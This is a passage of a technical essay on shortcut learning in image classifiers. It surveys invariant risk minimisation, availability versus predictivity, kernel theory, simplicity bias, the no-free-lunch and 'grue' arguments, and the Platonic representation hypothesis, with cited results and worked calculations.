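where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$ and $E$ is the number of environments. Colour fails this condition. Because the problem is very hard to solve exactly, practical versions penalise the gradient of each $R^e$ with respect to $\beta$, which is zero when $\beta$ is the best classifier.

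Two environments are enough to expose one unstable feature, but several unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose a picture has two spurious measurements, each with noise of variance 1. Their averages for the positive class are (2, 1) in one environment and (1, 2) in the other, with the signs reversed for the negative class. Each measurement is more informative in one environment than in the other, but their sum averages 3 for the positive class in both. The best classifier for the sum is therefore the same in both environments, and IRM accepts it. In a new environment where the positive class averages (−1, −1), the sum predicts the wrong class. A third training environment with averages of (1, 1) would have exposed the sum as unstable.

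Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved the general version in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. Each environment adds one equation that a deceptive combination must satisfy. In the linear case with $d_e$ spurious dimensions, IRM finds the intended solution if the number of environments $E$ is greater than $d_e$. If $E \le d_e$, some predictor that uses spurious features meets the condition and has a lower loss than the intended one. This holds even with unlimited data from each environment, so more examples from the same environments would not help. The number of spurious dimensions in photographs is unknown and may be very large.

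For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the intended solution on almost all the training data and satisfies the penalty almost perfectly, but behaves like an ordinarily trained model in any sufficiently different environment. The training environments for such models therefore have to cover the range of conditions in which people will use the model, however many environments there are. With that coverage, ordinary training should also do well.

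The failures these results describe are possible but not inevitable. The original paper reports that two environments were often enough in its experiments, although its theory required many more. However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes cases in which two environments contain enough information to identify the stable features, but the practical version of IRM still fails to find them.

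In benchmark tests, ordinary training was hard to beat. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 networks for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, comparing nine methods on seven image datasets, each with several environments. They held out one environment at a time for testing. When they tuned every method on held-out data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2%.

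However, most of these datasets hardly test what IRM is for. Their environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, differ in how objects look but probably not in which features indicate the label. The exception is the set of coloured digits, where the result depended on which environments were used for tuning. IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% when tuned on the training environments, but 70.2% and 58.5% when tuned on the test environment. Using colour raises the score on the training environments, so tuning on them favours settings that make IRM ineffective.

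### What someone has to know

Each of these methods replaces knowledge that the original labels lack:

| Method | Labels needed besides the class | What someone must know |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, fixed group weights, discarding images | The shortcut's value for every training example | The shortcut |
| Last-layer retraining | The shortcut's value for a small balanced set | The shortcut |
| Swapping textures or backgrounds | None | The kind of shortcut, and how to change it without changing the class |
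| Invariant risk minimisation | The environment of every training example | That shortcuts vary between the environments and the core feature does not |

Some methods try to infer the groups. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, treats the examples the network gets wrong as likely exceptions, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. It still needs shortcut labels on the examples used for tuning, and it can pick up only one of several shortcuts. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on UrbanCars learn the background first. When the first round lasted one pass over the data, the method reduced reliance on the background and increased reliance on the object, but when it lasted two passes, the reverse happened.

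Other AI models can take over part of the work. In one of Alavi's methods, a model captions the images that a classifier gets wrong and those it confidently gets right, and a language model uses the differences to guess at shortcuts. The method correctly identified the background on Waterbirds and both shortcuts on UrbanCars. With exact tools for changing these shortcuts, worst-group accuracy exceeded that of last-layer retraining on both datasets. When an image generator made the edits instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 80.0%, because most accepted edits failed to change the kind of background. A language model also discards guesses about the object itself, so someone has to specify the object of interest.

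Mistakes in this process can greatly reduce accuracy. When Alavi randomised the backgrounds but also swapped the bird for one of the other class in 5% of images, without changing the label, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

### Data from the web

Training on billions of images from the web might make such efforts unnecessary, because such a varied collection should contain exceptions to almost any shortcut. Whether it does depends partly on where the correlation comes from. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds being near water, from those introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature on all the waterbird pictures. Combining many sources can weaken the second kind. The first kind remains, although the combined data contains a larger number of exceptions to it.

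Cartons on the web really do tend to have watermarks, at least in the photographs that manufacturers post. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of up to two billion captioned images used to train versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They tested many models by adding a watermark to ImageNet's test images:

| Model | Trained on | Fall in overall accuracy (points) | Rise in accuracy on cartons (points) |
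|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 26.7 | 40 |
| Vision transformer (large) | ImageNet | 6.2 | 34 |
| Vision transformer (huge), first trained to fill in hidden patches | ImageNet | 3.5 | 30 |
| CLIP (large) | 400 million web images | 4.9 | 12 |
| CLIP (huge) | 2 billion web images | 3.6 | 16 |

The web-trained models rely on the watermark much less than the ResNet does, but web data is not the only reason. A transformer trained on ImageNet alone lost as little overall accuracy as the larger CLIP model. The rise on cartons looks smaller with web data but doesn't disappear, and going from 400 million to two billion images brought no further improvement.

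Scale also affected different shortcuts differently. Developers pre-trained one transformer on 3.6 billion Instagram images. When they then trained only its last layer for the task, it relied on backgrounds almost twice as much as the same architecture trained on ImageNet, but when they fine-tuned the whole network, it relied on them slightly less than the ImageNet model did.

These models date from 2022 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how much current models rely on shortcuts. Alavi's 2026 experiments include a more recent test, though again with a CLIP model. After fine-tuning on the watermarked bird photographs, the model showed the same Whac-A-Mole pattern as the ResNet, and so did a version in which only the last layer was changed. Pre-training on web data did not stop the model from picking up shortcuts in the much smaller dataset it was later trained on.

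## Ease of learning: why one of several predictive features is used

When a bird, its background and a watermark all predict the label, a network could use any of them or a mixture. The usual explanation for which features it uses is that some are easier to learn than others. Testing this explanation requires separating ease of learning from reliability, since a network may rely on a feature just because it usually predicts the label correctly.

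### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, make this separation. The predictivity of a feature is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data. If the sign of a number $z_i$ serves as the feature's guess at the label $y$, its predictivity is

$$\rho_i = \Pr\big(y = \mathrm{sign}(z_i)\big)$$

Availability is how easily a given model can extract the feature from its input. It has no comparable formula, so the researchers built datasets in which they could raise or lower it. Each example starts from two hidden numbers, a shortcut $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. Both tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other, with some overlap, so each is sometimes wrong. The network receives 100 inputs that mix the two:

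$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut larger in the input but no more accurate. In a variant, the researchers passed the core feature through extra random nonlinear layers, which the network has to undo.

A network can be right to use the less predictive feature, because the best possible rule uses it too. In these data the core feature is right 90% of the time. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the best rule gives it about 0.4 times the weight of the core feature. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how closely each network's answers followed the shortcut rather than the core feature, and subtracted the same score for the best rule. They call the difference the shortcut bias.

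When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied on it more than on the core feature, even though the core feature was more predictive. In one example, the bias toward the shortcut was 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1. Deeper networks had a larger bias, and hiding the core feature behind extra layers also increased it.

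Images gave the same result. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square, with one predictive feature encoded in the colour of each shape. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network over-relied on the circle's colour, even when it predicted the label less reliably than the square's. In photographs from Waterbirds, networks used the bird more when the researchers enlarged it, removed patches of the background, or removed the background's colour. These edits did not change how reliably the background predicted the label, so predictivity cannot explain why the networks used the bird more.

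Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer with ReLU or tanh was enough to produce one. In the two-feature example, a linear model trained by gradient descent did favour the stronger feature, but those features always agreed in training. Here each feature is sometimes right when the other is wrong, so there is a single best linear weighting, and making the shortcut 64 times as large only makes its best weight 64 times smaller. A nonlinear network can fit the same examples in many more ways, which is probably why the size of a feature affects how much the network relies on it.

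### Several cues that are equally good

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made the cues equally predictive. They used simple drawings that varied in colour, shape, scale and orientation. In the training images, each class had its own colour, shape, scale and orientation, so any one cue gave the right label. The test images combined the cues freely. If a test image had the colour of class 3 and the shape of class 2, the network's answer showed which cue it was using.

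The researchers tried a fully connected network, a small ResNet and a vision transformer, and on the drawings all three relied most on colour. The fully connected network and the vision transformer were about 33% accurate on the other cues, as expected from networks that use colour alone to choose between three classes. The ResNet also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The rankings barely changed over ten random starts. When the researchers left out the preferred cue, the networks relied most on scale in the drawings and gender in the faces.

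To see why, they looked at the space of all weight settings. They first trained each ResNet to use a single cue, such as colour or orientation, by giving it data in which only that cue predicted the label. The loss stayed low over a wide, flat region around a colour network, but the region around an orientation network was narrow and steep. They then moved each network's weights some distance in a random direction and retrained it on the ambiguous drawings. Colour networks returned to using colour even after a large move, while networks trained on other cues drifted towards colour. They measured the size of each cue's region by how far a network could be moved before it lost that cue.

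They also estimated how complex each cue is, by finding the smallest ResNet that could learn it when it was the only cue that predicted the label:

| Cue | Rank in use (ResNet) | Rank by size of region | Weights needed to learn it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Scale | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | more than 273,000 |

Complexity ranks the cues exactly as the ResNet used them. The size of the regions does so except for scale and shape. Scimeca and colleagues link the two columns through a theoretical result about drawing weights at random. The probability of getting a function $f$ is at most about

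$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. This fits the preference of untrained ReLU networks for simple functions. However, the formula is only an upper bound. It implies that complex functions are rare, but a particular simple function could be rare too.

### A single pixel

Even a very small feature can be highly available, although the results on circles and backgrounds might suggest that availability is mostly a matter of size. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) changed one pixel, about a thousandth of the total, in every training image of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The pixel had the same position and colour in every image of a class. Training on these images reduced accuracy on unchanged test images from 94.0% to 15.6% for a ResNet-18 and from 89.0%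 to 18.0% for a small vision transformer. Guessing would give 10%.

To choose the pixel for each class, Wu and colleagues searched for the position and extreme colour that differed most, and most consistently, from the original images at that position. High contrast and a fixed position can evidently make up for a tiny area, as the bright pixel in the comparison of SGD with Muon also suggests.

A ResNet-18 trained on the original photographs classifies 99.5% of the altered training images correctly, so it already has a nearly perfect solution that doesn't depend on the pixel. But when the researchers fine-tuned such a network on the altered images, it still came to rely on the pixel.

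### What a very wide network learns first

One theory predicts from the data and the architecture which features a network will learn fastest. It applies to networks so wide that training barely changes any single weight. The output $f$ is then almost a linear function of the weights $\theta$, and a quantity called the neural tangent kernel describes how learning spreads from one example to another:

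$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

If the kernel is large for two examples, a training step that corrects the output for one also moves the output for the other. In a very wide network, $K$ hardly changes during training. With squared loss, very small steps and outputs that start at zero, the errors on the training examples then follow

$$\frac{d}{dt}(y-f) = -\eta K\,(y-f)$$

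where $y$ and $f$ are the lists of labels and outputs, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $K$ is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training examples. This table has eigenvectors $v_i$, which are patterns of outputs across the examples that $K$ only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. The part of the error that lies along each pattern shrinks independently of the rest:

$$\langle v_i,\, y-f(t)\rangle = e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,\langle v_i,\, y\rangle$$

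Patterns with large eigenvalues are therefore the first that the network learns. Eigenfunctions extend them to inputs outside the training set.

The remaining step is to find out which patterns have large eigenvalues. Lim and colleagues worked this out for a linear network on the clustered data described in the section on the loss function. The eigenvalue for a cluster's direction is

$$\lambda_k = \sigma^2 + \pi_k$$

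where $\pi_k$ is again the cluster's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ the variance within clusters. Suppose that two large clusters, in which the shortcut is right, each hold 45% of the examples, and two small ones, in which it is wrong, each hold 5%. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the eigenvalues are 0.55 and 0.15. By the time the error along a large cluster's direction has fallen to 1% of its initial size, 28% of the error along a small cluster's direction is left.

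Lim and colleagues also checked small convolutional networks with ReLU. The leading eigenfunctions responded mainly to an added patch in images of digits and to the background in Waterbirds.

A simpler calculation gives a similar result without a network. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, measured how much of the variance between images each feature explains in a set of coloured digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time. Colour explained 25.4% and the digit's class 16.6%. The gap between colour and shape is probably far larger. Because colour and digit usually go together, the average images of the two digit classes also differ in colour, by about 0.8 times as much as the average red and green images do. That difference alone would account for $0.8^2 \times 25.4\%$, or 16.3%, of the variance, which leaves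 almost none of the 16.6% for the digit's shape.

Hermann and colleagues used kernel theory to compare two features with amplifications $a_1$ and $a_2$ and class averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, where a larger average means higher predictivity. They proved that a wide two-layer ReLU network is more sensitive to feature 1 if

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2$$

so greater availability can make up for lower predictivity. A feature that is right 85% of the time has $\mu = 1.04$ and one that is right 90% of the time has $\mu = 1.28$. The less reliable feature therefore needs to be only 1.24 times as large to win. But the proof assumes almost no variation within each class, and the two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, so it establishes the direction of the bias and says little about its size.

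Their companion theorem, that linear networks have no such bias, is weaker than it sounds. In the limit they study, a linear network has only one eigenfunction, so rescaling a feature can only multiply the whole prediction by a constant. The sensitivity measure is unaffected by this constant, and would be zero even for a rule that used only the larger feature.

### Where the kernel account stops holding

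The theory describes networks whose kernel stays fixed. At ordinary widths, the kernel changes during training as the network develops new features, so Li and colleagues used a different kind of theory.

The starting weights also determine the kernel, so pre-training can change which feature is easier to learn. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats in photographs where the animal's colour matched the label 95% of the time. They measured the availability of a set of labels by how closely it aligned with the leading eigenvectors of the network's current kernel. In a network with random starting weights, the colour labels were more available than the true labels, and the network relied on colour. After pre-training on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, the true labels were more available, and the network relied more on species.

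Learning speed can also fail to predict which feature the final network uses. In a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds, labelling by background was less available than the correct labelling, and the network's answers were slower to match the background labels at first. Yet the finished network's answers on test images were closer to the background labels than to the correct labels. Early in training, the network had called every bird a landbird. This was right for 78% of the images and happened to match the correct labels better than the background labels, so the correct labelling seemed easy to learn.

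### Ease depends on the whole setup

If how easily a feature is learned depended only on the feature, a shortcut that did more harm than another in one architecture should also do more harm in the others. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) fine-tuned four pre-trained image classifiers on three datasets. The table gives the error rates, in per cent, on test images without the shortcut, first after training without the shortcut and then after training with it in 127 of every 128 images.

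| Network | CIFAR-10, digit as watermark | Waterbirds, background | CelebA, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 (convolutional) | 7.2 → 52.4 | 2.5 → 25.3 | 6.0 → 21.3 |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 4.3 → 25.3 | 2.1 → 18.2 | 5.9 → 19.4 |
| DeiT-Ti (transformer) | 3.4 → 17.5 | 2.0 → 19.9 | 5.8 → 20.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T (newer convolutional) | 1.9 → 11.6 | 0.8 → 10.9 | 5.8 → 20.8 |

The watermark harmed VGG-11 more than the gender shortcut did, but harmed ConvNeXt-T less. ConvNeXt-T was the model least affected by the watermark and the background, but it had no advantage on CelebA.

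Tsoy and Konstantinov then asked which layers were responsible. They trained pairs of networks side by side, one on clean data and one on data with the shortcut, and made the two share some of their layers. This let them measure how far a group of layers encodes the spurious feature, leading later layers to use the shortcut. They could also measure how far the group loses core features, so that errors remain even when later layers learn from clean data. The spurious feature was encoded mostly in early and middle layers, and core features were lost mostly in the last ones, but no single block of layers accounted for either effect.

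Where the encoding took place depended mainly on the dataset, which explained 45.7% of the variance, and the architecture (26.3%). Together they explained 83.8%, more than the 72.0% their separate shares add up to, so particular pairings of dataset and architecture also seem to matter. (The paper's introduction gives the joint figure as 87.0%.) Where the forgetting took place depended more on the optimiser (33.5%) and on how often the shortcut appeared in the data (21.0%).

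Randomness in the data and randomness in the optimiser can pull in opposite directions. Li and colleagues added random noise to the coloured digits and found that networks relied more on colour, although the noise carries no information about the label. Their analysis of a simplified kernel suggests why. If a feature's strength $\beta$ is at or below the noise level $\sigma$, the leading eigenvectors lose almost all trace of it. Above that level, the squared overlap between the feature and its eigenvector is

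$$1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}$$

so noise that leaves a strong colour signal mostly intact can bury a weaker signal from the digit's shape.

Smaller batches, which make each optimiser step more random, reduced the reliance on colour. The trained network's gradients grouped the images by colour when every step used the whole training set, but by digit when each step used a batch of 128. Both networks fitted the training data perfectly and had similar i.i.d. accuracies, 97.1% and 98.1%.

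Li and colleagues also prove that full-batch training favours the shortcut and small batches favour the core feature, but the proof assumes that the network already contains a separate subnetwork for each. It models training examples as players in a game who switch between the two subnetworks, which is very different from how training is ordinarily described. The experiments are better evidence, though only for one simple task.

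The loss function also affects how easy a feature is to learn, because gradient starvation under cross-entropy makes this depend on the other features in the data.

### Is "easiest" more than a name for what was learned?

Geirhos and colleagues claim that networks always learn the easiest solution. If the only evidence that a solution was easy is that a network learned it, the claim is true by definition and doesn't help predict which solution a network will learn.

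Some of the research reasons this way. Hermann and colleagues found that networks used the background in Waterbirds more than its predictivity warranted, and concluded that the background must be more available. Lim and colleagues chose their shortcut labels for real photographs by looking at what the trained networks predicted, and then showed that these labels were more available than the true ones. Their tests on coloured and patched digits avoid the problem because the shortcut labels came from the colour or the patch alone.

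Other studies set how easy each feature is to learn before training begins. Hermann and colleagues did this by setting the size of each feature or altering the backgrounds. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) uses a task in which difficulty has a precise meaning. Each feature is a string of $d$ bits, and its value depends on whether a hidden half of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The network has to learn which half matters. There are 252 possible halves for 10 bits and 184,756 for 20, so the length of the string sets the difficulty.

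Which strings a network can learn depends on the rest of the setup. Simple fully connected networks performed better on long strings and kept improving with more data. Transformers were less affected by wrong labels but performed poorly on long strings. With a limited number of training steps, more data could make a transformer less accurate, because it fitted the larger dataset more slowly. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, since the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings.

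Scimeca and colleagues come closest to a fair test of the claim. They measured the complexity of each cue in separate training runs, and the ranking matched the one from runs in which the cues competed. With only four cues, however, a random ranking would match one time in 24. The complexity measurements came from ResNets, so it is less clear how well they reflect ease of learning for the other architectures, although those also relied on colour.

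Paren lists several other definitions of "simple", including low frequency, few straight pieces in the decision boundary, and how easily the feature can be read out of an untrained network. He expects them to agree on most natural features. But anyone making a claim about the "easiest" solution needs to choose one definition before training, because otherwise they can switch to another whenever a prediction fails. For instance, a single pixel is a hard feature judged by its area but an easy one judged by the results.

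The claim that networks always learn the easiest solution is too strong for any measure of ease fixed in advance. The small-bird experiment is a counterexample for kernel alignment, and the ResNet in Scimeca and colleagues' study used several cues at once. McCoy and colleagues' results are a more general problem. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT that differed only in random seed, and the copies relied on word overlap to very different degrees. Either some copies did not learn the easiest solution, or the easiest solution depends on the seed, in which case nobody could have identified it beforehand.

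The evidence better supports the weaker claim that, among features that predict the label about equally well, a network tends to rely most on those that a similar network, trained in the same way, learns quickly or with few weights when each is the only useful feature. To test this on a new set of features, researchers could measure how easily a network learns each one separately, predict which ones it will rely on most, and then train on all of them together. The prediction could turn out to be wrong.

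## The intended solution: whether anything in the setup favours it

How easily a network learns a feature depends on the data, the architecture, the loss and the optimiser. What the makers want is not on that list. This suggests an argument that nothing in the setup favours the intended solution. It has four premises:

1. More than one rule fits the training data.
2. The loss compares these rules only on the training examples, and an i.i.d. test compares them only on examples from the same distribution.
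3. The architecture can represent more than one of these rules.
4. The optimiser's preferences among them concern the geometry of weights and features, such as the size of a gradient, and not anyone's purpose.

Training therefore produces the intended rule only if the optimiser's biases happen to favour that rule or were chosen to favour it.

The stars and moons example satisfies all four premises, but a premise can fail in other setups. For example, a fully convolutional network cannot represent the position rule, and a shortcut no longer fits the data if there are enough exceptions to it. In such cases, either someone who knew about the shortcut arranged this, or the makers were lucky with their data.

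A formula makes the argument sharper. Training takes a dataset $D$, an architecture $F$, a loss $L$, an optimiser $O$ and a random seed $s$, and returns a rule:

$$f = T(D, F, L, O, s)$$

The intention can affect $f$ only by affecting what someone puts into the brackets. People with different intentions, like the imagined maker who wanted a position detector, can supply the same five things, and they then get the same network. So no setup can favour the intended solution under every possible intention. But real developers may intend similar solutions, and these may also resemble the solutions networks tend to learn. This argument therefore doesn't show how often training fails to produce what developers intend.

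### Counting the labellings that remain

The argument has two older roots, one in mathematics and one in philosophy. The mathematical one is the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes $2^3 = 8$ kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not. A learner sees the labels of six kinds and has to predict the other two, for which four labellings remain. If it predicts "not tasty" for the first and "tasty" for the second, its error is as follows:

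| True labels of the two unseen kinds | Share of predictions that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Not tasty, not tasty | 1/2 |
| Not tasty, tasty | 0 |
| Tasty, not tasty | 1 |
| Tasty, tasty | 1/2 |

The four numbers average one half. Any other pair of predictions gives the same numbers in a different order, so every learner has this average on the unseen inputs, even one that predicts the opposite of whatever it has seen.

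The average gives each of the 256 labellings of the eight kinds the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Whatever labels the first six kinds have, the seventh is tasty in exactly half of the labellings that still fit, so the learner can't infer anything about it from the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw the more modest lesson that no method working from data alone succeeds in every situation, and that every such method therefore needs an inductive bias.

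The count also applies to shortcuts, where the unseen inputs are those that the training distribution never produces. Each star or moon can be reduced to three yes-or-no features: shape, size and position. In training the three always agree, so only two of the eight combinations ever occur, however many images there are. A rule that labels those two correctly gets a perfect i.i.d. score however it labels the other six, so there are $2^6 = 64$ such rules. The shape, size and position rules are three of the 64, and any two of them disagree on four of the six unseen combinations.

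### Green and grue

Most people would dismiss nearly all of those 64 labellings as contrived, but the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the evidence alone doesn't justify dismissing them. Suppose an object is "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it before some future date, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds first observed after that date.

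The date in the definition of "grue" does not make it a more artificial word than "green", because which word needs a date depends on the words one starts with. If "bleen" is defined the other way round, as blue before the date and green afterwards, then "green" means grue if observed before the date and bleen otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would therefore need a date to define "green". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the puzzle means that learning by induction requires a distinction between predicates that one may project onto new cases and predicates that one may not. Evidence supports a rule only relative to such a choice of predicates.

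Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions. Kahane argues in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (online 2022) that this doesn't solve the problem. Even if it did, it would help little against shortcuts. Goodman designed "grue" to be odd, but "grass" is as ordinary a word as "cow", and people have made plenty of good predictions with both.

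A network starts with pixels and no words, so the closest thing it has to entrenchment is earlier training. In Lim and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs, pre-training on ImageNet made species easier to learn than colour. Earlier training helps when its tasks needed the same distinctions as the new one.

### Real data are simple, and so are networks' preferences

The best reason to expect the intended rule is that real data look nothing like a random draw from all labellings. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this case in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in some fixed language that outputs a given string. Among all strings of a given length, at most a share $2^{1-k}$ can be output by a program at least $k$ bits shorter than the string. If the 4,000 labels of the stars and moons were random, the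 chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter could output them would be at most about one in 500,000.

Real labels can be compressed far more. Anyone who has the images and a classifier that gives each correct label a probability of 0.99 can write down all 4,000 labels in about 58 bits, since each takes $-\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.0145$ bits. The classifier also takes up space, but its size doesn't grow with the number of labels. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of real image and table datasets in this way, counting the size of the network, and could reject the idea that the labels were random.

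Experiments found the same bias towards low complexity in neural networks. Convolutional networks built for photographs could generalise on tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, when the tables were rearranged into images, even though such tables have no spatial structure. GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences that a short formula generates, and even untrained language models gave higher probability to simpler sequences. If the world and the networks are both biased towards simplicity, the average over all labellings is a poor guide to learning in practice.

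Wilson adds a guarantee. Let $\hat R(h)$ be the error rate of a rule $h$ on $n$ training examples and $R(h)$ its expected error rate on new ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $K(h)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $h$ in bits. A short rule that fits the data will probably do well on new data, however many weights the network has. Earlier researchers used a bound of this type to show that a network with millions of weights would get at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images wrong.

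Wilson also notes that networks can learn a property that designers used to build in by hand. After training, vision transformers can respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks do, although nothing in their architecture requires it. He attributes this to symmetry being a way to compress the data. This is evidence that a preference for simplicity can lead to what people want.

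However, like Madhow and Wang's theorem, the guarantee covers only the training distribution. Suppose the position rule takes 100 bits to write down and the shape rule takes 1,000, and both fit all 4,000 images. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on the error rate is 9.5% for position and 29.5% for shape. The shortcut gets the better guarantee, which is correct for i.i.d. images. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the problem they address from failures on out-of-distribution examples.

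### Simple in which language?

A preference for simplicity is also indefinite until someone specifies how to measure simplicity. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, examines the claim that program length provides a universal measure. A translator can convert programs from any general-purpose programming language to any other, so the length of the shortest program that produces a given string differs between two languages by at most a constant, roughly the length of the translator. But the constant depends on the languages, and for any particular string, a suitable choice of language can make the difference as large as one likes.

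Which rule counts as simple depends on the programming language used to describe it, just as it depends on the vocabulary in the "grue" problem. Position is simple for a fully connected network, whose input is pixels. A system whose input was a list of outlines without coordinates could easily detect shape but could not detect position.

Assuming that the world follows patterns a computer could generate doesn't remove the need for a bias either. Sterkenburg presents an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by running the program and always adding a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. A computer can generate this sequence, but the program never learns to predict it. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) draws the related conclusion that learning theory can justify a method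 relative to a chosen model of the problem, but that no model, however simple, has an absolute justification.

Simplicity can still be a useful guide, but we have to check whether the kind of simplicity a network favours matches the given task.

### When the simpler rule is the shortcut

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out when a preference for short descriptions leads to the robust rule. They imagine a learner that picks the rule $p$ with the lowest total cost

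$$J(p) = L(p) + N\,D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule, $N$ the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ the number of extra bits needed per label compared with the best possible predictor. A longer rule 2 with more accurate predictions overtakes a shorter rule 1 at

$$N^* = \frac{L(p_2)-L(p_1)}{D(p_1)-D(p_2)}$$

Their test uses handwritten digits, and the label depends on whether the digit is small or large. Its colour is a simple shortcut. A watermark in the last column of pixels is a complicated one, because a network has to memorise many patterns to use it. With invented but plausible costs, the formula gives:

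| Rule | Length (bits) | Extra bits per label | Cheapest when $N$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.12 | below 19,000 |
| Digit | 2,000 | 0.02 | 19,000 to 900,000 |
| Digit and watermark | 20,000 | 0 | above 900,000 |

A preference for simpler rules therefore favours the shortcut when the shortcut is simpler than the intended rule, and favours the intended rule when the shortcut is more complicated. If colour predicted the label as well as the digit does, the denominator in the first comparison would be zero, and the learner would never switch from colour to the digit.

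Real networks followed the predictions closely. Across versions of the task, the dataset sizes at which they changed their main feature had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. They changed gradually, whereas the idealised learner switches at once. In the version with informative watermarks, networks relied on the digit most at intermediate dataset sizes. Beyond that point, more data from the same mixture of sources made them rely more on the watermark, moving them away from the intended rule.

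Marty and colleagues measure the length of a rule by how much data the same kind of network needs to learn it, so "short" means short for that learner. Pre-training could therefore change a rule's length. If it cut the digit rule in the table from 2,000 bits to 300, that rule would overtake the colour rule at 2,000 examples instead of 19,000. But pre-training could also shorten the rules for the shortcuts.

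A preference for simple functions can be unwanted even when there is no shortcut. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to design a network's activation function for each dataset. The algorithm repeatedly trained a fresh network, measured its accuracy on held-out examples, and adjusted the function's shape. For image classification, however, it started from ReLU, ended with a smooth version of it, and gained very little, so the usual preference for simple functions evidently suits that task.

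The result changed when the network had to output the digit as a number for the same images instead of choosing among ten classes. The learned activation functions then clearly helped, and networks that computed more complex functions were more accurate. Ordinary networks tended to do worse than decision trees on 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in an input, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. The learned activation functions closed that gap. On modular addition, such as $(x_1 + x_2) \bmod 27$, they made networks learn about ten times faster.

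The study tested shortcuts with images that each combined a handwritten digit and a small photograph, both of which indicated the class. A ReLU network used only the digit and did no better than chance on test images where only the photograph was informative. A learned activation function could make the network rely more on either part, but Teney and colleagues had to specify which part they wanted by supplying held-out images in which only that part was informative. Even then, with enough training the network came to rely mostly on the digit.

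### Do capable models converge on the right categories?

Another reason for optimism is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the hypothesis is that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data and type of input. A representation is the set of internal values a model computes for an input. The idea, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it, is that images and texts are projections of one underlying reality, which good models recover. If that reality comes divided into birds and backgrounds, one might hope that models will divide it as their makers do.

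A common test for convergence compares neighbours. For each of 1,000 captioned pictures, it finds the ten nearest pictures in a vision model and the ten captions nearest to the picture's caption in a language model, then counts how many of the ten match. About 1% would match if the models were unrelated. Other measures compare all the distances between items.

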